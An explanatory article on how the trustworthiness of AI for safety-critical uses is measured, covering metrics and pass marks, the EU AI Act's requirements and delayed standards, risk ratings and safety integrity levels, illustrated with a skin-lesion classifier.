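# Measuring whether AI is trustworthy enough for safety-critical use

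## What it means to measure trustworthiness

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help with tasks where an error can injure or kill someone, such as reading medical scans and steering cars. Before such a system is used, the developer, the hospital or company that buys it, a certification body or a regulator has to judge whether it is good enough. Trustworthiness assessment is an organised way of making that judgement, and it draws on safety engineering, software testing and medical statistics. Its aims come mostly from laws and ethical guidelines, which require AI to be reliable, fair, transparent and under human control but seldom define these qualities numerically.

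ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in how the system behaves. According to the notes to the definition, the relevant characteristics depend on the product and its context, and verifiability includes measurability and proof by objective evidence. A system that works well therefore doesn't meet the definition if nobody can check its performance.

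A program that helps dermatologists with skin lesions (moles and other marks or growths) illustrates most of the ideas. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) tries out its assessment method on this program. The dermatologist photographs a lesion, the program classifies it as benign or malignant and gives information to help interpret the result, and the dermatologist decides on treatment.

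### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that a dermatologist may have towards the classifier, while trustworthiness is a property of the classifier itself, a distinction that *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) takes from philosophy. A doctor may trust a poor classifier because its output looks precise, or ignore a good one after a single memorable mistake. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that perceived trust, which rests on users' beliefs, can be an inaccurate guide to how trustworthy a system is. A survey in which nine in ten dermatologists say they trust the classifier therefore measures their attitudes rather than the classifier's trustworthiness.

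*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the field conflates trust, a psychological state, with the system properties that would justify it. Some of the papers used questionnaires or counted how often people went along with the AI's answer, while others computed technical scores. Thirty-four gave no explicit verification or validation, meaning they didn't check against objective evidence that the system had the qualities in question. Five of the other nine relied on surveys. Because the sample comes from ethics conferences, it is a poor guide to what makers of aircraft or medical devices do, but it shows that a paper on "trustworthy AI" can easily leave the system itself untested.

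*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes "trust metrics" for medical systems, including the share of outputs with a complete evidence trail and the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Both are properties of the system, so under the ISO/IEC definition they bear on trustworthiness, and calling them "trust" metrics adds to the confusion between the two terms. The metrics are a conceptual proposal and still need empirical validation.

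Trust still matters when a human makes the final decision, because relying on the AI too much or too little affects what happens to patients. Assessors therefore have reason to study both problems, but they need to measure them separately from trustworthiness.

### Requirement, metric, pass mark and evidence

The requirement "The system shall be sufficiently accurate" doesn't specify what to count or how high the count must be, so no system can clearly fail it. Making it testable takes several steps.

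The assessor derives an objective from a risk. For the lesion classifier, the risk is an untreated cancer, and the objective is that the program should rarely label a malignant lesion benign. A metric is a defined quantity that indicates how far the system meets the objective, here the share of malignant lesions that the program flags. Before testing, the assessor sets a pass mark, which is the value the metric must reach, and justifies it by the risk. Evidence is whatever shows that the system reaches the pass mark, such as a test report that records which images the testers used, who established the true diagnoses and what the results were.

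Choosing a metric is separate from choosing the score a system must reach. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes a recommendation for machine translation based on the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Under this recommendation, a score of 35 is enough for social media posts, but medical letters should score at least 45 because a bad translation could do more harm. The catalogue sets no universal thresholds because a value that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Developers must choose target intervals and show that they are suitable.

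A developer who chooses the pass mark can choose one that is easy to meet. Setting the mark before testing prevents the most blatant abuse, which is to run the test and then declare the result sufficient. The developer's justification for the mark may still be weak, so someone else needs to review it closely.

Evidence also has to include a statement of uncertainty. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's national measurement institute, calls any measurement without one incomplete. Suppose a classifier flags 19 of 20 malignant lesions in one test and 950 of 1,000 in another. Both results are 95%, but the first is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, while the second is compatible only with rates down to about 93.5%.

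### Why trustworthiness has no unit

Measuring a table's length means comparing it with a reference length, the metre. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023), from the French research programme Confiance.ai, applies this strict notion of measurement to AI. It concludes that trustworthiness cannot be measured in this sense, because it is not a physical property and there is no reference quantity of the same kind to compare it with. An assessor can, however, place each attribute of trustworthiness on a scale.

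Scales differ in the comparisons they allow. On a nominal scale, two things can only be the same or different, such as a melanoma and a common mole. An ordinal scale adds an order but no distances. If dermatologists rate the program's explanations from 1 to 5, a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good, and averaging the ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, which nobody has established. On a numerical scale, distances are meaningful, and often ratios are too. A classifier that misses 4% of cancers misses twice as many as one that misses 2%.

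Metrologists have debated where measurement begins on this ladder. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition, counts ordinal properties as measurable quantities but uses the term "examination" for nominal properties. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), an earlier draft by the committee responsible for the text, explains that only numerical quantities have units.

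Under the wider definition, trustworthiness means meeting stakeholders' expectations, so systems can be ranked by overall trustworthiness only after someone decides how much weight to give each quality. For example, one lesion classifier may catch more melanomas while another performs more evenly across skin tones. A clinic may prefer the first and a patients' group the second, without either making a measurement error. Any single trustworthiness score includes a decision about weights, which is why Confiance.ai treats combining the attributes as a multi-criteria decision problem.

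Some attributes are easier to place on a scale than others. Accuracy has well-established metrics, but usability and interpretability depend on human judgement, and Mattioli and colleagues want rigorous procedures for handling that subjectivity. In 2024 Levene and colleagues saw no clear consensus on how to measure explainability, partly because an explanation that satisfies a clinician may mean nothing to the patient.

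### Where the lists of qualities come from

The oldest source of ideas about trustworthiness is dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. Mattioli and colleagues trace one influential scheme to Avizienis and co-workers, who used dependability as an overall measure of quality covering security, safety, reliability and maintainability. These engineering concerns apply to railway signals as much as to neural networks.

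Ethical and social qualities became part of trustworthiness through policy. In 2019 a European Commission expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover accountability, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, human control over the system, privacy and the handling of data, robustness and safety, and the well-being of society and the environment. Poretschkin and colleagues adapted these requirements into six dimensions for testing individual products: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Their catalogue has no separate dimension for societal and environmental well-being, and it puts auditability under transparency rather than under accountability, where the expert group had placed it.

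Lists of trustworthiness characteristics overlap but don't match. ISO/IEC gives fifteen characteristics as examples, and fairness is not among them. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, while safety and reliability came up in three each. A ready-made list reflects the interests of the people who wrote it, so using one for a safety-critical system can mean measuring a lot about transparency and little about failure. Choosing characteristics based on the application's risks partly guards against this.

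### The procedure in outline

Brunner and colleagues, applied mathematicians and safety researchers in Zurich, start from risk and build on the Fraunhofer catalogue. Their framework is compact enough to explain step by step, using the lesion classifier as an example.

1. Define the application domain and identify the stakeholders. For the classifier, this means stating which cameras, body sites and patients it is for, and whom its errors affect.
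2. Assess the risk of the application as a whole. A missed melanoma can kill; a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy. The framework follows the EU's risk categories here, while the Fraunhofer catalogue rates each dimension separately.
3. Set objectives that would bring each risk down to an acceptable level, from the first concept to the day the system goes out of service.
4. Give each objective criteria and, where possible, metrics with target values.
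5. Choose the means of compliance: processes, documents and technical methods. Examples would be a procedure for reporting missed cancers, a record of where the training images came from, and a method for detecting blurred photographs.
6. Assess the system dimension by dimension. The quality and coverage of the data come first and on their own, because every dimension depends on them and would otherwise repeat the same demands.
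7. Assess across dimensions. This step covers changes during operation and whether an auditor could trace what happened. It ends with the question of whether the overall risk has fallen as far as it had to.

In practice, a failed test sends the developer back to the data or the model, and sometimes back to the application domain, which may have been defined too broadly. Levene and colleagues therefore describe their life cycle as iterative.

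Brunner and colleagues report that the trial on skin lesions confirmed that the framework is useful. But their paper gives no pass marks or test results for the classifier, so readers can see how the steps fit together but cannot check whether they would distinguish a good classifier from a poor one.

### The running example in figures

The classifier works with images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs. The data set holds 25,331 images, of which Brunner and colleagues class 20,181 as benign and 5,150 as malignant. *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* lists eight types of lesion in the images, including 4,522 melanomas, 628 squamous cell carcinomas and 3,323 basal cell carcinomas. The melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas add up to exactly 5,150, and no other combination of the eight types does. The "malignant" class therefore appears to leave out basal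 cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Under that definition, a program that labels a basal cell carcinoma benign is scored as correct. The description of the application should define the positive class before anyone computes a metric.

For each lesion there are four possible outcomes.

| | Lesion is malignant | Lesion is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
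| Program does not flag it | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

Two metrics follow from the table. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the program flags, TP / (TP + FN), and one minus sensitivity is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it leaves unflagged, TN / (TN + FP). Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the program flags a lesion. With a lower threshold, the program catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the developer can easily push either metric on its own towards 100%.

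To see what these metrics mean in practice, suppose dermatologists at a clinic use the program on 100,000 lesions a year, of which 2% are malignant, and make the final decision on every lesion. These figures are invented and stay the same wherever the example returns. They give 2,000 malignant and 98,000 benign lesions a year. Raising the program's sensitivity by one percentage point would therefore catch 20 more cancers a year, and raising its specificity by one point would prevent 980 false alarms.

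The low share of cancers makes some familiar metrics misleading. A program that labelled every lesion benign would be right 98% of the time in this clinic but would miss all 2,000 cancers. A hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct in about 70% of its flags on the ISIC images, where a fifth of the lesions are malignant. In the clinic it would flag 1,800 cancers and 9,800 benign lesions, so fewer than 16% of its flags would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity do not change with the share of cancers in this way, but they can change if the clinic's cancers are harder to recognise than those in the archive, for example because patients come in earlier.

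Both metrics describe only the program. A false negative leads to an untreated cancer only if the dermatologist also misses the cancer, and a true positive helps the patient only if the dermatologist acts on it.

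## What laws and standards require to be measured

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum sensitivity for the lesion classifier. The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Its technical requirements, Articles 9 to 15, apply to high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview for the public, gives examples ranging from robot-assisted surgery to exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. The same seven articles have to cover all of these uses, which helps explain why they contain so few numbers.

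### What Articles 9 to 15 ask for

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must supply | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | Which metrics, and what values |
| 10 | Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | How to measure these properties, and how much is enough |
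| 11 | Technical documentation | A file that includes the metrics and test reports | What the results must be |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs of events | The full list of events for a given system |
| 13 | Transparency | Instructions that cover performance and limitations | How well users must understand them |
| 14 | Human oversight | Means for people to monitor and override the system | How many errors people must catch |
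| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of each, and a declaration of the accuracy level and metrics | What level is appropriate |

Article 9 is close to the procedure outlined earlier of choosing a metric, setting a threshold and then testing. The word "probabilistic" suggests a threshold that allows for chance, such as a minimum sensitivity and a required level of confidence that the true sensitivity reaches it. The Act does not specify the confidence level or the size of the test, and critics have faulted it for neglecting statistical testing.

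A provider can correctly declare an accuracy level under Article 15 without showing that the level is "appropriate". Suppose the lesion classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and the provider states this in the instructions. The declaration is correct, and the clinic can calculate that the classifier will miss 400 of its 2,000 cancers a year. The provider and a supervising authority could still disagree about whether 80% is appropriate.

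The remaining articles mostly state their requirements in words, but some can't be checked without measurement. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research centre, says standards are expected to specify how providers should choose data-quality metrics and what evidence should support the choice. For human oversight, standards are expected to include criteria for testing whether the oversight prevents or reduces harm, with people taking part where necessary. An assessor of the lesion classifier might show dermatologists some of its wrong answers and count how many they correct.

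### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The lesion classifier belongs to the second group if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble include late standards and late preparations by national authorities and assessment bodies.

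Systems on the market before these dates come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lesion classifier that went on sale in July 2028 and stayed the same could therefore remain exempt from Articles 9 to 15 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation also moved AI in machinery into the same category as AI in cars and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The laws for each of these sectors are to include corresponding requirements later, so a manufacturer of industrial robots will have to look for its measurement duties in machinery law.

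One amendment makes it easier to measure whether a system works worse for some ethnic groups. An assessor needs data on people's ethnic origin to do this, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Organisations that use these systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may now do the same where strictly necessary. A hospital could use this to compare the classifier's miss rates between ethnic groups among its own patients.

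### The state of the European standards

EU product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then counts as a harmonised standard, and providers who follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

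Work on the harmonised standards is far behind schedule. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard had been published. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027.

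The table follows the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, with later changes added. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
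| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229, part 4 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, submitted for public comment in May |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the citation date for EN 18286. The cybersecurity draft should follow fairly soon, since iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The risk management draft bears most directly on the thresholds in Article 9. Its drafters finished it in December 2025 and, as an extra step, sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

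EN 18286 concerns how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It changes rather little about measurement, although CEN-CENELEC writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything". The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, so a provider who follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that the system's accuracy is appropriate under Article 15.

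The standards still in draft are unlikely to set many pass thresholds either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. But the JRC thinks it may be impossible for standards to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It thinks standards should mainly ensure that providers can demonstrate that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective. The accuracy draft fits this view, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI in any sector. Such a document can explain how to justify a threshold, but no single accuracy figure would make sense for both surgery and job applications. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a narrower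 standard on evaluating computer vision, though that field still includes software for detecting both pedestrians and melanomas.

### What the international standards supply

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has published 44 standards and is working on 48 more, by Portail Qualité's count. Several deal with measurement, mostly by providing definitions and methods.

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of the characteristics that make up an AI system's quality. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* describes it as a source of consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality, and as a way to check whether a set of requirements is complete. Using the list, the lesion classifier's developer might notice that it has set a target for accuracy but not for robustness.

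ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to calculate performance in classification, and the version under development also covers other tasks such as recommendation. A shared method lets two laboratories compute the same sensitivity from the same results. They still have to decide whether to count a basal cell carcinoma as malignant, and that choice can change the sensitivity more than a difference in formula would.

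The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the second part as a methodology for formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that can prove a property for a whole range of inputs, unlike tests on individual images. An assessor might try to prove that the classifier's answer for a given photograph stays the same under any change in brightness up to a certain limit. Someone still has to decide what that limit should be and for how many photographs the proof must succeed.

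The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers reducing unwanted bias in classification and numerical prediction.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. JRC observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to individuals from a particular product. Suppose a certified company sells two lesion classifiers, one with a sensitivity of 95% and the other with 80%. Both come from the same management system, so a clinic can't use the certificate to determine which is more sensitive. The certificate is some evidence that the company has procedures for setting targets and handling complaints, but the clinic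 needs the test results for the product it is buying.

### Measurement without limits in the United States

Like the AI Act, the draft risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves the choice of threshold values to the developer. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) describes the framework as a process for managing risks, which NIST did not intend as a checklist for certifying compliance. Organisations use it as a foundation for their own schemes. The AI Act goes further by legally requiring tests against thresholds.

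New York City's law on AI in hiring and promotion is more specific about the metric. An independent auditor has to check for disparate impact by comparing how often a tool favours members of different groups, and the employer has to publish the result. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that the law sets no threshold for compliance and doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications. An employer with a very uneven result could meet the audit requirement by publishing it, though applicants and journalists would see the figure.

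In 2022 Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a pilot scheme for testing fairness, explainability and robustness against attacks, partly to learn which metrics would be useful in later regulation.

### The dispute over fixed numerical limits

US law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator may use in a year, with different limits for different capacities. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM use this as an example of regulation in a mature field. It took decades to develop these limits and the test procedures, labels and revision rules that go with them.

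Performance limits set by law are easier to enforce than thresholds chosen by the provider. If the law set a minimum sensitivity for lesion classifiers, an authority would only have to show that a product fell below it. Under the AI Act, the authority may have to argue that the provider's own threshold was inappropriate, against a company that knows the system far better. Legal limits would also let businesses find out before launch whether they comply, and buyers could compare products that had all passed the same test.

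The main objection to standardising assessments is that AI has too many uses. Piorkowski and colleagues note that fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and that where fairness is relevant, there are more than 70 metrics to choose from. They see a conflict between standardising an assessment so that systems can be compared and adapting it to each use, and they offer no general solution.

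A developer can also meet a fixed limit without improving the program. If a law required 95% sensitivity, the developer of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could comply by lowering the threshold at which it flags a lesion. If specificity fell to 80% as a result, the clinic would catch 100 more cancers a year and receive 9,800 more false alarms. To prevent this, the law would need a second limit for specificity. It would also have to prescribe the test images, because an easier set would raise both figures. More broadly, European public audit institutions worry that too much attention to numerical metrics can come at the expense of compliance and fairness, as Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) report in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*.

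A minimum that looks strict when lawmakers adopt it may be lax a few years later, when most products do much better. Standards are supposed to be easier to update than laws, but more than three years passed between the Commission's first request in May 2023 and the first citation in the Official Journal. Some critics would also object to any further burden. The legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too demanding and that the postponement only provided more time.

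The refrigerator example supports numerical limits for a narrow type of product with an agreed test. "High-risk AI" is far too broad a category for such limits, but "software that helps dermatologists classify photographs of skin lesions" might be narrow enough if specialists could agree on the test images and on what counts as malignant. The limit would then belong in a standard for that one product rather than in a general law. Without such a standard, the classifier's provider sets the pass mark, and anyone who wants to challenge it has to examine how the provider rated the risk.

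## Rating the risk and setting the level of evidence

A provider who has to justify a pass mark needs to know how much harm a wrong answer could do. A risk rating is a systematic estimate of that harm, and it helps decide how much evidence the system needs before anyone relies on it. The AI Act's risk categories are too coarse for this, since exam-scoring software and surgical robots both count as high-risk.

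### How to make a rating

The assessor starts by writing down the intended use, because the same software can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. A lesion classifier that quizzes medical students injures nobody directly, but in a clinic it can delay cancer treatment. Intended use matters even more for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many different products. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) sets and tests requirements for the finished application, because a foundation model has no single context of use to analyse. The description should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as patients photographing their own moles at home with a phone.

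The next step is to list the people an error could harm and write a harm scenario for each, meaning the chain of events from the error to the injury or loss. For the lesion classifier, the obvious scenarios are a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy. In a less obvious one, the clinic buys a new camera that records colours slightly differently, and the classifier misses more cancers for months before anyone notices.

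For each scenario, the assessor then grades how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and what chance a person has to step in. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers grade severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (the driver or someone else can easily avoid the harm) to C3 (avoiding it is difficult or impossible). The top grade in all three gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Each step down in any factor lowers the result by one level, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

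The standard doesn't apply to clinics, but its rule can serve as an illustration. A missed melanoma can kill, and the clinic sees 2,000 malignant lesions a year, so severity and exposure both get the top grade. If the program sent patients home on its own, the rating would be D. It would drop one level, to C, if a dermatologist normally noticed the program's mistakes.

### Four degrees of human involvement

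"A human checks the output" can describe very different arrangements. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish four degrees of human involvement, and the table shows what each would mean for the lesion classifier.

| Degree | What the human does | Example from the catalogue | The lesion classifier in this role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Makes every decision; the AI only assists | Decision support | The dermatologist uses the output as a second opinion |
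| Human-in-the-loop | Operates the AI or confirms its actions, and can correct them | Text suggestions in a messenger | The program drafts "biopsy" or "discharge" and the dermatologist confirms |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervises, and steps in when something unexpected happens | Spam filter | The program discharges patients; a dermatologist can call them back |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Decides only whether to use the AI and how to set it up | Robot vacuum cleaner | A machine in a pharmacy gives people a result with no doctor involved |

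The clinic in the running example uses human control. The rating for autonomy and control rises down the table, and Poretschkin and colleagues give a high rating to systems that offer users few or no ways to intervene. But they base the reliability rating on the damage that wrong outputs could do *without* deliberate human revision, so having a dermatologist present doesn't lower it.

That rule is cautious, but justified, because people tend to accept automated decisions uncritically, which researchers call automation bias. A system can then run with more autonomy than anyone intended. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and misses 100 cancers a year. If the dermatologists catch 80 of them, 20 patients go untreated. If the dermatologists become busy or complacent and catch only 40, 60 patients go untreated, although the clinic still formally has full human control.

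### The protection requirements analysis

Poretschkin and colleagues begin their assessment with a "protection requirements analysis", which they took from the German government's IT security scheme. The assessor rates each of the six dimensions low, medium or high according to the damage that a malfunction or a breach of requirements could cause. In a later, more detailed risk analysis, the assessor considers how often the damage might occur.

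The assessor can set aside a dimension whose risk is rated low, but has to justify the rating in writing using the catalogue's definitions. For example, the fairness risk is low for a program that predicts machine failures. The transparency risk is low for a door that opens by face recognition, because a guard who doubts the result can look at the person and gains nothing from a list of facial features. The reliability risk can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no appreciable damage, a program that gave random answers would do just as well and there would be little point in assessing the system.

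Applied to the lesion classifier, the catalogue's definitions give roughly these ratings:

| Dimension | Rating | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High | The output is sensitive and influences treatment, and it may be worse for some skin tones |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | The program can sway the dermatologist, who still decides on every lesion |
| Transparency | High | The catalogue's own example of "high" is a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace |
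| Reliability | High | A wrong output can lead to bodily injury |
| Safety and security | High | A faulty or manipulated program can lead to the wrong treatment |
| Data protection | High | The photographs are part of patients' files |

Two of these ratings are debatable. Autonomy and control would be high if the clinic used the program to decide which patients see a dermatologist. For safety and security, "high" seems the better choice because there are few steps between a missed melanoma and a death. A developer could still argue for "medium", which covers systems that can't cause *direct* physical injury, because the program never touches a patient. The catalogue also gives a high rating to a diagnostic application that decides on treatment, whereas the lesion classifier only advises.

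Since none of the six ratings is low, the analysis does not reduce the assessor's work here. It saves much more work for something like a factory forecasting tool, where the assessor may be able to drop several dimensions. The difference between medium and high has less effect, because the assessor examines the same risk areas in both cases. A high rating may still call for special attention, and it affects how the assessor later judges the residual risk. The analysis therefore helps the assessor more in deciding what to examine than in deciding how much evidence to demand.

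### FDA's two factors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links evidence more closely to risk. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. It is not binding, and FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026. It would not govern the lesion classifier, because FDA refers developers of medical devices to other guidance, but its main ideas come from an engineering standard for medical devices and fit the example well.

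In this framework, the assessor rates two components of model risk separately and then combines them. "Model influence" is how much weight the AI's output has relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision would be.

The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Nothing else informs the choice, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence and the model risk are also high. In the second case, an AI system checks by camera whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the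 consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

How the company uses the model can change the model's influence on a decision, but not the consequence of a wrong one. A wrong decision about a melanoma has a high consequence however the clinic uses the lesion classifier. A dermatologist who examines the lesion before seeing the output reduces the classifier's influence, much as the batch samples do. If the dermatologist sees the output first, the check is less independent and should count for less.

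### What a higher rating changes

The FDA wants stricter performance criteria and more detail for high-risk models than for low-risk ones. For some low-risk models, it may ask for minimal information about the model, its data and its evaluation. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a Swiss certification scheme that also adapts the rigour of the evaluation to the risk level. Neither approach specifies exactly what an assessor should demand, but the lesion classifier shows what might change with the level of risk.

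The pass mark is the most obvious thing to adjust to the risk. If the program sent patients home by itself, every cancer it missed would go untreated, so it would need a higher sensitivity than a program that gives a second opinion.

The test should also make it less likely that a program passes by luck. At 95% confidence, a program whose true sensitivity is below the pass mark has at most a 5% chance of passing, and at 99% confidence, at most 1%. FDA and Poretschkin and colleagues don't tie a particular confidence level to each rating, so the assessor has to choose one and defend it. Raising the confidence level without adding test images will cause more good programs to fail.

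A higher risk rating also requires evidence from conditions closer to real use. Results on archive images may be enough for a teaching aid. A clinic needs results from patients and cameras like its own. If it uses the program for second opinions, it also needs evidence of how well dermatologists perform with the program, because patients receive the decision the two reach together.

Finally, the rating affects who should check the program. A developer's own test report may be enough when little is at stake. At a higher level, an outside expert should review the report, and at the highest level, the expert should test the program on images the developer has never seen. Poretschkin and colleagues note that such independent tests provide more assurance than the developer's documented results.

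### Safety integrity levels and their failure rates

Industrial safety engineers have graded evidence by risk for decades. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a machine when someone reaches into it. Engineers who follow it identify situations that could injure or kill people and rate the risk of each. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), they then have to show that a component's probability of failing from random faults stays below a set maximum, and use prescribed methods to avoid systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design.

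The maximum failure rate depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). Under the standard, this rate is measured in failures per use for parts that rarely have to act and in failures per hour for parts that run continuously, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024).

| Level | Rare use: dangerous failures per use | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
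|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The strict end of SIL 4 allows one failure in a billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years. Other industries have similar targets. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. The target for British nuclear reactors is a frequency below 10⁻⁷ per year for accidents that could kill more than 100 people.

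Railways use the hourly figures for SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts them with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and gives the need for higher integrity levels as the reason railways don't yet use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The conclusion is plausible, but the two figures have different units. Accuracy is a share of inputs, while the limits are rates per hour. To convert one into the other, the assessor multiplies three quantities:

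hazards per hour = dangerous situations per hour × probability that the AI misses one × probability that every other safeguard fails

Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the AI misses 1% of obstacles, and there is no other safeguard. That gives 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. SIL 4 requires a rate below 10⁻⁸, so the AI would have to miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. With these invented figures, a 1% miss rate is a hundred times too high for SIL 4, but it would be borderline if obstacles were a hundred times rarer.

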